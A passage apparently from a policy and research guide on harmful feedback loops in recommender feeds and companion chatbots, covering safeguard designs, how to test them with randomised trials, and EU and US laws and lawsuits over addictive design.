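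Saunders and colleagues found that homicides in Chicago had begun to fall before the police introduced the list, so they did not credit the list with the decline. The city had about four fewer homicides a month after the list was introduced. But when the researchers repeated the analysis as if the list had started in each of the previous six months, they found declines of 4.1 to 6.3 homicides a month. An assessor can run the same check on a claim that a product caused harm.

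### What would count as evidence of a population effect

The most convincing evidence would come from randomising whole communities. For example, a company could introduce a chatbot's memory feature in 20 randomly chosen towns and delay it for a year in 20 others. Researchers would survey random samples of residents in all 40 towns, including people who never use the chatbot, and compare the two groups of towns on average loneliness, how much it varies between residents, and the share of people above a threshold set in advance.

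If loneliness rose more in the towns with the feature, including among non-users, that would be strong evidence that the harm spread beyond users. If it rose equally everywhere, the feature probably did not cause the rise. The number of towns matters more than the number of residents surveyed, because a difference between two towns could be due to a factory closure in one of them, however many people respond.

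This design works less well for social networks, because people in different towns see each other's posts. Researchers could instead randomise groups that have little contact with one another, such as speakers of different languages. Where they can't randomise, they could use a product's staggered release across countries. If the product causes the harm, the harm should appear in each country only after the release, be greater where more people use the product, and be weaker or absent in similar countries that are still waiting for it.

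Researchers also need to trace how harm spreads from users to the wider population. If creators spread it, their posts should change before their audience does. If institutions spread it, researchers should find records that officials saw the AI's output and acted differently because of it. An effect on the population may be real even if nobody knows how it spread, but researchers then wouldn't know which part of the loop to change.

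## Choosing a safeguard and testing whether it works

A company can weaken a harmful loop at five points, and a change at each point has a typical drawback.

| Point in the loop | Possible change | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user has to do | Add pauses, or a visible "Not Interested" button | Quick to build, and the model can stay the same | People get annoyed or find ways round it |
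| Which reactions the system records | Ask people what they want | The system can learn about regret and rejection | Few people answer, and their answers can mislead |
| What the system optimises | Penalise risky material, or reward benefits that appear later | Reaches people who never open the settings | Someone has to define and measure harm |
| What the system remembers | Let notes about a user expire | Mistakes no longer pass from one chat to the next | Useful facts and warnings disappear too |
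| How fast the system updates | Adjust the feed or retrain the model less often | More time to notice a problem | Recovery is slower as well |

Matias and Wright also discuss banning an algorithm. A ban suits systems whose harms clearly outweigh their benefits, but banning automated content moderation, for example, could expose millions of people to racist threats. They add that companies often announce changes to their algorithms without publishing evidence of what the changes achieved.

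### Friction and user controls

Friction deliberately makes an action slower or harder. Switching off autoplay is a mild form, and in the invented example of the dieting videos it cut the loop gain from 0.9 to 0.5. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested six stronger forms on a chatbot. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight short paragraphs: one with each design, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI. They rated how strongly they felt the writing was their own, from 1 to 5. With the ordinary chatbot, the average rating was 2.0 and participants sent an average of 2.13 messages per task.

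| Design | Rise in sense of ownership | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot only asks questions | 2.25 | 3.42 |
| Prompts need at least 20 words, and replies are about half as long at most | 1.92 | 3.38 |
| Each reply is one sentence | 1.38 | 6.04 |
| Replies are visible for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 | No increase |
| Users draft their own answer before the chatbot replies | 1.04 | 3.46 |
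| Users hold down four keys to read a reply | 1.00 | No increase |

All six designs also increased workload and frustration, and people took longer on average with each of them than without AI. Most designs helped people remember what they had written. Average recall was 38% with the ordinary chatbot, 78% with the design that only asked questions, and 88% without AI.

One-sentence replies nearly tripled the number of messages. A company that treats messages as a sign of interest could therefore mistake a frustrating restriction for a popular feature. Some people also got round the rules. One padded prompts with strings of repeated letters to reach 20 words, and another pasted in the chatbot's own earlier text.

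The sessions lasted about an hour and covered topics such as nuclear power, so they can't show whether friction would slow a delusional spiral or reduce emotional dependence. Many participants wanted to switch the friction on and off themselves. That would make it less annoying, but people who are deeply absorbed in a chatbot may be the most likely to switch it off. The "Not Interested" button has a similar weakness, because it works only if people decide to press it.

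### Recording what people want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that watching what users do won't always lead a company to the best design, even if the company only wants to make them happy. They compare a video platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

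Their model gives each user a thoughtful side, which knows when it has had enough, and an impulsive side, which may carry on regardless. After each item, the thoughtful side still wants another with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of pulling the user straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". The average number of items watched is

T = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

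The first term is the number of items the user wanted, and the second is the number watched after that. If a wanted item is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere, the user's average net benefit is

S = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the user wants five items. The table shows what happens as the company changes the feed.

| Feed | Items wanted | Items watched | Net benefit |
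|---|---|---|---|
| No temptation (p = 0) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| More tempting (p = 0.8) | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| More satisfying (p = 0, q = 0.89) | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| As tempting as possible before the user quits (p = 0.91) | 5 | 15 | 0 |

The second and third feeds produce sessions of the same length, so an A/B test that measured only session length would show no difference between them, although one is worth three times as much to the user. If the company can change only p, maximising session length leads to the last feed, where the user gains nothing by visiting. If the feed were any more tempting, the user would stop visiting, so engagement rises steadily as the feed becomes more tempting and then suddenly collapses.

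The model also suggests that break reminders may help on some feeds but just be a nuisance on others. Suppose one item in ten is a break that has no value, tempts nobody and leaves the user's wish for more videos unchanged. In a feed with p at 0.9, the average session falls from 14 items to about 10, and the net benefit rises from 1 to about 5. With p at 0.1, the same breaks reduce the net benefit from 9.9 to 9.3.

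This model is theoretical and assumes that the content doesn't change in response to the user, but it still gives a good reason to record more than behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people after a session how satisfied they are, or how long they had wanted to stay. There are too few answers to train a recommender, but they can show whether longer sessions go with more satisfaction or less. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising regret, because regret would also be zero if people never opened the app.

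Other researchers build feeds from what people say they want. *Bonsai* (2025) lets users describe their intentions in their own words. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) uses a survey of each person's values to set the weights in their feed. In its first experiment, 141 people saw pairs of feeds and tried to pick the one that ranked posts by a particular value. Testing whether people notice the difference is a sensible first step. But a feed can match someone's stated values and still keep them up at night or, as Milli and colleagues warned, show them more of what they already agree with.

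### Changing the objective

A company can also keep the same signals but change what the system does with them. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose a formula called RankAid for people who may be suicidal. It adjusts the score that an ordinary recommender gives each item:

new score = r − α·v·ρ + β·v·τ

Here r is the original score, v is the user's current vulnerability, ρ is the item's risk and τ is its potential to comfort, all between 0 and 1. The weights α and β set the strength of the penalty and the bonus, and a score can't fall below zero. For a user who is not vulnerable, v is zero and the score stays at r.

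If both weights are 0.2 and the user is in extreme crisis, a bleak film with an original score of 0.70, a risk of 0.8 and a comfort value of 0.2 falls to 0.58. A gentle comedy with an original score of 0.50, a risk of 0.1 and a comfort value of 0.8 rises to 0.64, so it now ranks above the bleak film.

Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues tested the formula on a public collection of film ratings, after a language model had labelled the films for risk and comfort. As simulated vulnerability rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful films in the top ten fell from 9.2% to zero. A standard measure of how well the ranking matched people's own ratings fell from 0.220 to 0.150. The researchers call this loss acceptable, though it is about a third of the original score.

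No real person received these recommendations. The test used the same labels to choose which films to push down and to count harmful films in the results, so the fall to zero was close to guaranteed. A real product would have to infer who is in crisis, which is sensitive and, as the chat-log study by Moore and colleagues showed, error-prone. The formula is a reasonable starting point for a trial, but there is no evidence yet that it protects anyone.

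The evidence on rankings meant to reduce political hostility is much better. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US election. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. The other three added news from credible outlets, posts that challenged stereotypes about each party, or political posts that a language model predicted both sides would value.

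The researchers named ten main outcomes in advance. Taking the five rankings together, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. The overall measure of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Neither well-being nor knowledge of the news changed significantly. People reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations, and the evidence for this (p < 0.01) is a little stronger than the evidence for the fall in polarisation (p < 0.05).

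Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. This weakens the objection that companies can't afford to change their rankings, although the benefits were also tiny. The benefits might be larger if a platform changed the feed for everyone, because the extension did not work in phone apps and creators had no reason to adapt to it. Stray and colleagues expect this, but their experiment could not test it.

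*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes an optional chatbot mode that companies would train and test for long-term benefit. Training would reward outcomes such as less regret and progress towards a person's goals. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, and could overrule it when it disagreed with them.

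The main technical difficulty is working out which reply caused an outcome. If someone is sleeping better six weeks later, hundreds of replies and a new job may all have contributed, whereas a thumbs-up applies to a single reply. Training therefore tends to rely on thumbs-up ratings. Anderson and colleagues make the mode optional to avoid paternalism, but this limits its reach, because some of the Reddit users described earlier sought affirmation and might never choose a chatbot that challenges them.

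### Memory and the speed of updates

A chatbot could forget its interpretations of a user after a few weeks but keep plain facts. It would then remember that someone has a sister but not that the relationship is difficult. This should stop one bad evening from affecting later advice. But a note that someone recently felt suicidal is also a kind of interpretation, and losing it could be dangerous.

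The tests of memory described earlier compared chatbots' replies but did not track what happened to users. To find out whether expiring notes help people, a company would have to use them for a random half of its users for several months.

Slower updates delay the loop's effect but don't prevent it. In the feed example with a loop gain of 0.9 and a daily push of 1 point, if the feed moves only half as far each day as it otherwise would, dieting videos are 3 points above the baseline after a week instead of 5.2, but they still end up at 10 points. When the push stops, the excess takes about two weeks to halve instead of one. If the gain is above 1, the effect still grows without limit, just more slowly. Slowing the loop is useful only if someone is checking for harm in the meantime and can act on it.

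### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

In 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps ran a campaign to get users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, most under 30 seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) found in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that the campaign had the opposite effect.

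From 29 April to 6 May, the app raised the ranking scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost made a clip more likely to appear and ended once the user had received one, so each person got at most one boosted clip in a feed of about 400 videos a day. The researchers analysed 100,000 users from this group and 100,000 from the control group, whose ranking stayed the same. A reminder reached 18.5% of the boosted group and 2.3% of the control group.

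During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost, and total use was 2.18% higher. After the boost ended, late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the first week and 3.6% higher in the eighth. Total use was up to 1% higher for the first six weeks, though some of these differences were only borderline significant, and by week seven the difference was no longer significant.

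These figures include everyone in the group, including the large majority who never saw a reminder. For people who saw one because of the boost, Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by an amount equal to 93% of the average user's late-night use. People on the app at 1 a.m. already use it more at night than average, so the rise relative to their own habits was smaller.

Two checks support the result. People who never opened the app at night during the campaign did not change their use, and neither group watched more live streams, which the boost did not affect. The reminder may even have worked on some people. Among those who had not used the app at night in the week before, late-night use was about 2% lower with the boost, but the difference was only borderline significant.

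#### What the recommender may have learned

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. Because it rarely showed them these videos, it recorded few reactions that could have changed its recommendations. The reminder broke this pattern. People watched a clip that the app would normally have left out, and the recommender counted this as interest and added related material that kept them watching.

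The feed did change after the boost ended. Over the next eight weeks, the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher than in the control group, anime 2.5% higher and celebrity entertainment 0.6% higher, while the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. These are relative changes, so gaming went from about 3.9% of the feed to 4.1%. Categories that often appeared in the feeds of celebrity fans tended to gain most.

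A rival explanation is that the clips worked as advertisements. Seeing a favourite actor might have made people want more celebrity videos, even if the recommender had learned nothing from the clip itself. To compare the explanations, Luo and colleagues divided viewing into two parts:

videos watched = videos recommended × share of recommendations watched

They reasoned that advertising would mainly raise the second part for categories close to celebrity entertainment. But people watched a larger share of what the app offered in almost every category. The increase was not clearly related to how close a category was to celebrity content (p = 0.23), although the recommendations were (p < 0.001). The researchers conclude that advertising alone is unlikely to explain the results.

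This evidence is weaker than it looks. If advertising had changed people's tastes, the recommender would have responded by offering more related videos, so both explanations predict the change in recommendations. The result for the share watched is not significant, but that doesn't prove there was no pattern. The clips may also have made people fonder of the app in general, which Luo and colleagues say they can't fully exclude.

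Late-night use might explain part of the change in the feed, because the ranking takes the time of day into account and people who stay up later may get more gaming and anime for that reason alone. The researchers expected the largest effects among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

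A further experiment could distinguish between the explanations. The app would show the reminder clips to two random groups but exclude one group's reactions from the recommender's data. If late-night use stayed high only in the group whose reactions were included, that would be strong evidence that the recommender had learned from reactions to the clips. If it stayed equally high in both, the clips must have changed the viewers. A third group could get the same message from someone unknown, to test how much the celebrities mattered.

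The random assignment is good evidence that boosting these clips increased use, whatever the mechanism. A plain sleep reminder on a dark screen might not have the same effect, because it is much less entertaining than a clip of a film star. The researchers didn't measure sleep or well-being, so the harm to users is plausible but unproven.

### How users got round Instagram's search restrictions

In 2012, after pressure from advocacy groups, Instagram blocked searches for some tags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. *#thyghgapp* (2016) analysed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had got round the restrictions by changing the spelling of tags, as in the paper's title, a variant of "thigh gap". *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) found that altered spellings became more frequent over time.

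Posts with the altered tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider eating-disorder community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016). Matias and Wright go further, saying that the restrictions unintentionally made Instagram more harmful to young people. That may be true, but Instagram kept no comparison group without the restrictions. People who were already more seriously ill may have been the most determined to keep finding each other. If so, posts with the altered tags would look worse even if the restrictions had made nobody more ill.

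The researchers suggested leaving the tags searchable but adding links on the results page to organisations that offer help, or suggesting terms related to recovery in the search box. Either change would give people less reason to invent new tags. Both would still need testing, because the sleep reminder also seemed harmless.

### Designing the test

A test of a safeguard needs a randomly chosen group that stays on the old version. Without one, a company can't separate the safeguard's effect from that of school holidays or another update. On a platform, the recommender learns from everyone, so reactions in one group can still change what the other sees. In the sleep-reminder experiment, this would probably have made the measured effect too small. Training a separate copy of the recommender for each group avoids the problem but costs more.

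Measurement should continue after the change ends. The celebrity campaign lasted about a week, but late-night use was still higher two months later. Follow-up also shows whether an effect depends on the safeguard staying in place. An effect that persists after the safeguard is removed suggests that the users, the recommender or both have changed.

When users affect one another, the company should randomise whole groups rather than individuals. If Instagram had blocked tags for random individuals, the new spellings would have spread to everyone else, and the comparison would have missed much of the effect. In a seven-week experiment on X, individual users who switched to a chronological feed did not become significantly less polarised. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimated the effect on the whole network and found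 that a chronological feed consistently made the debate less segregated. This estimate depends on a model of how people engage, so an experiment with whole groups is still needed.

Randomising groups requires more people, because members of a group tend to resemble each other. The number needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m−1)·ρ

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between groups. With groups of 200 and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is about 11. A test that would need 400 individuals for each version then needs about 4,400 people, or 22 groups.

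A test must measure more than engagement. One that measured only use would have counted the sleep reminder as a success. A single measure of benefit is not enough either, since the political rankings reduced polarisation but made people's experiences slightly worse. For a sleep reminder, the obvious measures are when people fall asleep, how rested they feel, and whether they stayed on the app longer than they had wanted.

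The company has to analyze results for vulnerable users separately and define who counts as vulnerable before the test starts. Otherwise it can search through dozens of subgroups until it finds a convenient result. The test also has to include enough vulnerable users. If 5% of users are vulnerable and the analysis needs 400 of them on each version, each version needs 8,000 users.

Finally, the company should decide in advance what result would make it withdraw the safeguard, when it will check and who will make the decision. Checking repeatedly without a statistical correction makes false alarms more likely. With ten checks at the usual 5% level, a change with no effect has nearly a one-in-five chance of appearing to have one. A small test can also miss real harm, so instead of waiting for proof of harm, the company could withdraw the safeguard unless there is evidence of benefit by a fixed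 date.

Withdrawal may not undo the damage. If Luo and colleagues are right, the recommender kept using what it had learned after the boost ended, so the company would also need a way to remove the reactions recorded during the boost from its data.

Suppose a video app wants to show teenagers a break screen after 30 minutes of use at night. It could introduce the screen in 40 randomly chosen schools for four weeks, leave the app unchanged in 40 others, and follow both groups for eight weeks afterwards. It would measure both sleep and use, and report separately on teenagers who had said beforehand that they slept badly. It would commit before the trial to removing the screen if average sleep fell by more than five minutes a night in either the full group or the poor sleepers. An independent researcher would check the results after two weeks and after four.

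## Meeting legal duties and assigning responsibility

In the European Union, the largest platforms have a legal duty to look for and reduce harmful effects of their design. In the United States, much of the pressure on companies comes from state laws on companion chatbots and lawsuits over product design.

| Law | Applies to | What an assessor should have ready |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | A yearly risk assessment that covers the recommender's design, and evidence that safeguards reduce the risk |
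| EU AI Act, Article 5 | AI systems, whatever the size of the company | An analysis of whether the system manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, and what harm could follow |
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots | A published protocol on suicide and self-harm, break reminders for minors, and yearly reports from July 2027 |
| New York's AI companion law | Companion chatbots | A crisis protocol and regular reminders that the companion is not human |

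### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include serious harm to physical and mental well-being, and platforms must consider how their recommender systems contribute. Article 35 requires platforms to take effective measures against the risks they find, so a platform can breach the DSA even if all the content it shows is lawful. Article 37 requires an independent audit every year.

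A risk assessment can identify a risk without examining the feedback loop behind it. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, describes this problem in TikTok's 2025 risk report. In the report, TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing of similar videos can harm well-being even when the videos follow its rules. But it rates this risk only as part of "Online Engagement Risks", a category that also includes dangerous challenges and social comparison. The whole category is rated "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them.

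TikTok's evidence for the lower rating doesn't test its main safeguard, "dispersion", which is meant to break up runs of videos that are permitted but may cause harm through repetition. TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, those removals don't show whether someone still receives a fifth permitted video on the same theme. TikTok also measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, which is weak evidence of their effect.

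A better assessment would track what people are shown after they watch a first video on a sensitive theme. Suppose 20 of the next 100 videos are on that theme without dispersion, and 12 are with it. Dispersion cuts exposure by 40%, but the platform still has to explain why 12 is acceptable. The platform should also report results separately for minors and adults, and check whether the videos become more extreme or keep people watching longer.

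Article 38 requires the same platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. This version weakens the link between what people watch and what they see next. But it doesn't have to be the default, and it can still use autoplay or rank posts by popularity. An assessor should check how easily people can find the option and whether their choice lasts. In a case brought by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta in October 2025 to stop returning Dutch users to a profiled feed after they had chosen a different one.

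### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission, which enforces these duties, issued three sets of preliminary findings on feed design in 2026. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation, and the company can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

In February 2026, the European Commission accused TikTok of failing to assess the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. In July, it made similar accusations against Meta over Instagram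 and Facebook. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) proposes that Meta switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender less dependent on engagement.

The November case against TikTok concerns the feedback loop itself. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators chose to study videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. Officials argued that repetition makes these videos harmful. They also said that dispersion is ineffective, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and "Not Interested" stops working after a while. The last claim partly fits the tests with automated accounts described earlier, in which rejected topics sometimes returned once an account resumed watching them.

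The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as watch time. That would change which user feedback determines the ranking, whereas a screen-time reminder leaves the ranking as it is.

Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos and obtained internal documents and data. This could be strong evidence of what the feed shows people, but proving that the exposure harmed them is harder. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, but this also makes it hard for independent researchers to check the results. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta case contestable.

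An earlier case ended without a fine in August 2024, when TikTok made a legally binding commitment to withdraw from the EU a programme that gave users points for tasks such as watching videos.

### Minors and two proposed EU laws

Article 28 of the DSA also covers smaller platforms, except those run by micro and small enterprises. It requires online platforms that minors can use to provide a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Commission's 2025 guidelines explain how platforms can do this. According to A&L Goodbody's *Protection of minors on online platforms DSA Guidelines*, recommender systems should not rely on implicit signals such as watch time unless the platform has assessed whether this is in minors' best interests. An assessor therefore needs a written justification for each implicit signal the platform relies on.

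In September 2026, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would make some of this advice binding. Reports differ on how strict it would be. Martin writes that platforms could not rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children, while Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, writes that they would have to stop using implicit signals entirely. Under the rule Martin describes, a platform might comply by adding a survey question to a ranking that still depended mostly on watch time.

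The proposal also covers chatbots that minors can use. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) explains that providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations except where safety requires it. Providers would have to assess risks before release, and all but the smallest would have to keep monitoring those risks afterwards.

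These rules address harm from repeated use more directly than a ban on particular replies does, but they don't define when attachment becomes dependency. Roeingh also notes that the proposal doesn't expressly cover model training, although training can produce the agreeable behaviour that makes a chatbot feel like a friend. A provider might still be liable for that behaviour, but the duty would not require it to examine which user reactions had shaped the training reward.

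The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed in November 2026, would protect adults as well. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Act's ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces would apply to every trader with an online interface, whereas the DSA's ban covers only online platforms. Traders would also have to let consumers switch off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Both proposals still need approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

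### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans two practices relevant to these loops. The first is using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The second is exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Each ban applies only if the practice materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

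The ban can apply even if the company did not intend the distortion, because Article 5 covers a system's effects as well as its objectives. The Act's introductory recitals also mention harms that accumulate over time. So a company can't defend itself just by showing that each reply was harmless.

The threshold is still high. The small fall in social satisfaction in the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots would probably not count as significant harm. A delusional spiral that led someone to give up medical treatment might count, but a regulator would have to show that the chatbot used a prohibited technique or exploited a listed vulnerability. Loneliness is not on the list, although a regulator could argue that severe isolation is a social situation, which is listed.

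An assessor testing compliance with Article 5 should identify the technique, the decision it changes, the people most exposed and the harm that could follow, although the article doesn't prescribe a report. If evidence for any of these is missing, a claim under Article 5 is weak, but the design may still breach another law.

### US laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across many interactions. The operator must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including by referring users at risk to crisis services. It must also publish details of the protocol. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI.

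When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours during a continuing interaction that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and covers users of all ages. It defines an AI companion partly by whether the system retains information from earlier sessions to personalise the relationship. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also tell users that the companion is not human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours as it continues, though they need not repeat the opening notice more than once a day. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

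Both laws define these products by repeated use, but most of the duties concern a single message or session. A teenager in California who talks to a companion for an hour every evening would spend 365 hours a year with it and might never see a three-hour reminder. In New York the same teenager would see a notice every day, but the law doesn't require the company to check whether the notices reduce dependence.

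An earlier version of SB 243 came closer to regulating the feedback loop by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed this duty before the final vote. The final law requires operators to report, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. A rise could mean that more users are in danger or that detection has improved, so an assessor would also need to know what happened to users after referral.

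### Lawsuits over social media design

Thousands of plaintiffs, including families, school districts and US states, have sued social media companies over features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and weak parental controls. The plaintiffs focus on design partly because Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from most claims that treat them as the publisher of other people's content.

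Courts disagree about which features this protection covers. In November 2023, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed product-defect claims over weak parental controls and age checks, but held that Section 230 blocked such claims over endless feeds and engagement-based algorithms. A month earlier, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the state court in Los Angeles had allowed negligence claims over similar features, because the plaintiffs alleged that the features caused harm regardless of the content.

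One of the Los Angeles cases went to trial in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., said that compulsive use of Instagram and YouTube since childhood had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%. Both companies said they would appeal, so an assessor who relies on the verdict should check for later rulings.

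Meta argued that her difficulties came from a troubled home life. Under California law, the jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, which means it could be one cause among several. The jury's decision was about one person, based on the evidence at trial, and doesn't establish that the same features harm users on average.

The jurors also had to disregard the content of the posts she saw. This makes it harder to bring a US claim about the 15-year-old with the dieting videos, because her harm depends on both the repetition and the subject. The EU's November case against TikTok doesn't have this restriction and relies on both.

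#### Free speech

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, gives companies another defence. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects posts according to its own content standards. The Court left open whether this applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A company that says its algorithm gives people what they want may therefore weaken its claim that the ranking expresses its own views.

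In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech and concluded that Section 230 did not protect them. The case concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after the app recommended a video of a choking challenge. Other courts still treat recommendations as publishing other people's content, so the outcome can depend on where a family sues.

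### Lawsuits over deaths after chatbot use

Section 230 applies less clearly to chatbots, since they generate their own replies. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that the companies had designed human-like characters that drew him into a harmful relationship. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The companies agreed to settle this case and several others in January 2026, so the courts did not reach a final decision on causation or free speech.

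In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. They blamed ChatGPT's memory, human-like expressions of empathy and constant validation, which they said had deepened his dependence over months. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had misused the product and had been at risk before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

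If that count is correct, a safety feature operated often, but the count can't show whether the other replies made him more or less likely to seek help. To judge that, an expert would have to read the conversations in order and consider what else was happening in his life.

### Who is responsible for the outcome

In its 2025 risk report, TikTok attributes some risks to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform". The YouTube experiment with bots described earlier is evidence for this view, because heavy viewers of far-right videos chose more partisan material than the recommender offered them. Adults also have a right to watch things that others consider bad for them, and a company can't prevent every harmful use of a general product.

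Critics answer that companies choose the signals and the defaults. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said the DSA makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users". In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) goes further, calling the design that many leading platforms share inherently toxic and asking for binding rules. That description is broader than the evidence supports, since the effects vary between designs and between people. But users can't choose which reactions the ranking software counts.

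Users' choices can't settle who is responsible, because those choices are part of the loop. In the invented example of the dieting videos, autoplay raised the eventual effect from 2 points to 10 without any change in the girl's tastes. The company is causally responsible for the 8-point difference if it could reasonably have left autoplay off. Whether it is also to blame depends on what it knew and what other users would have lost without autoplay.

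An assessor can prepare for this question while mapping the loop. For each signal and default, the assessor should record who approved it, what alternatives that person considered and what evidence they had at the time. The assessor should also record whether users could change the setting and how many did.

A company's own experiments can become evidence of what it knew. Martin describes the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg, he was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. His being in that group doesn't prove that the changes would have saved him.

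The case also shows a risk of using control groups, which good tests need. Withholding a safeguard from people becomes harder to defend once there is evidence that it works. Before such a test begins, an assessor should ask whether the control group includes children or people at known risk, how long the test will last, and who has the authority to end it early.
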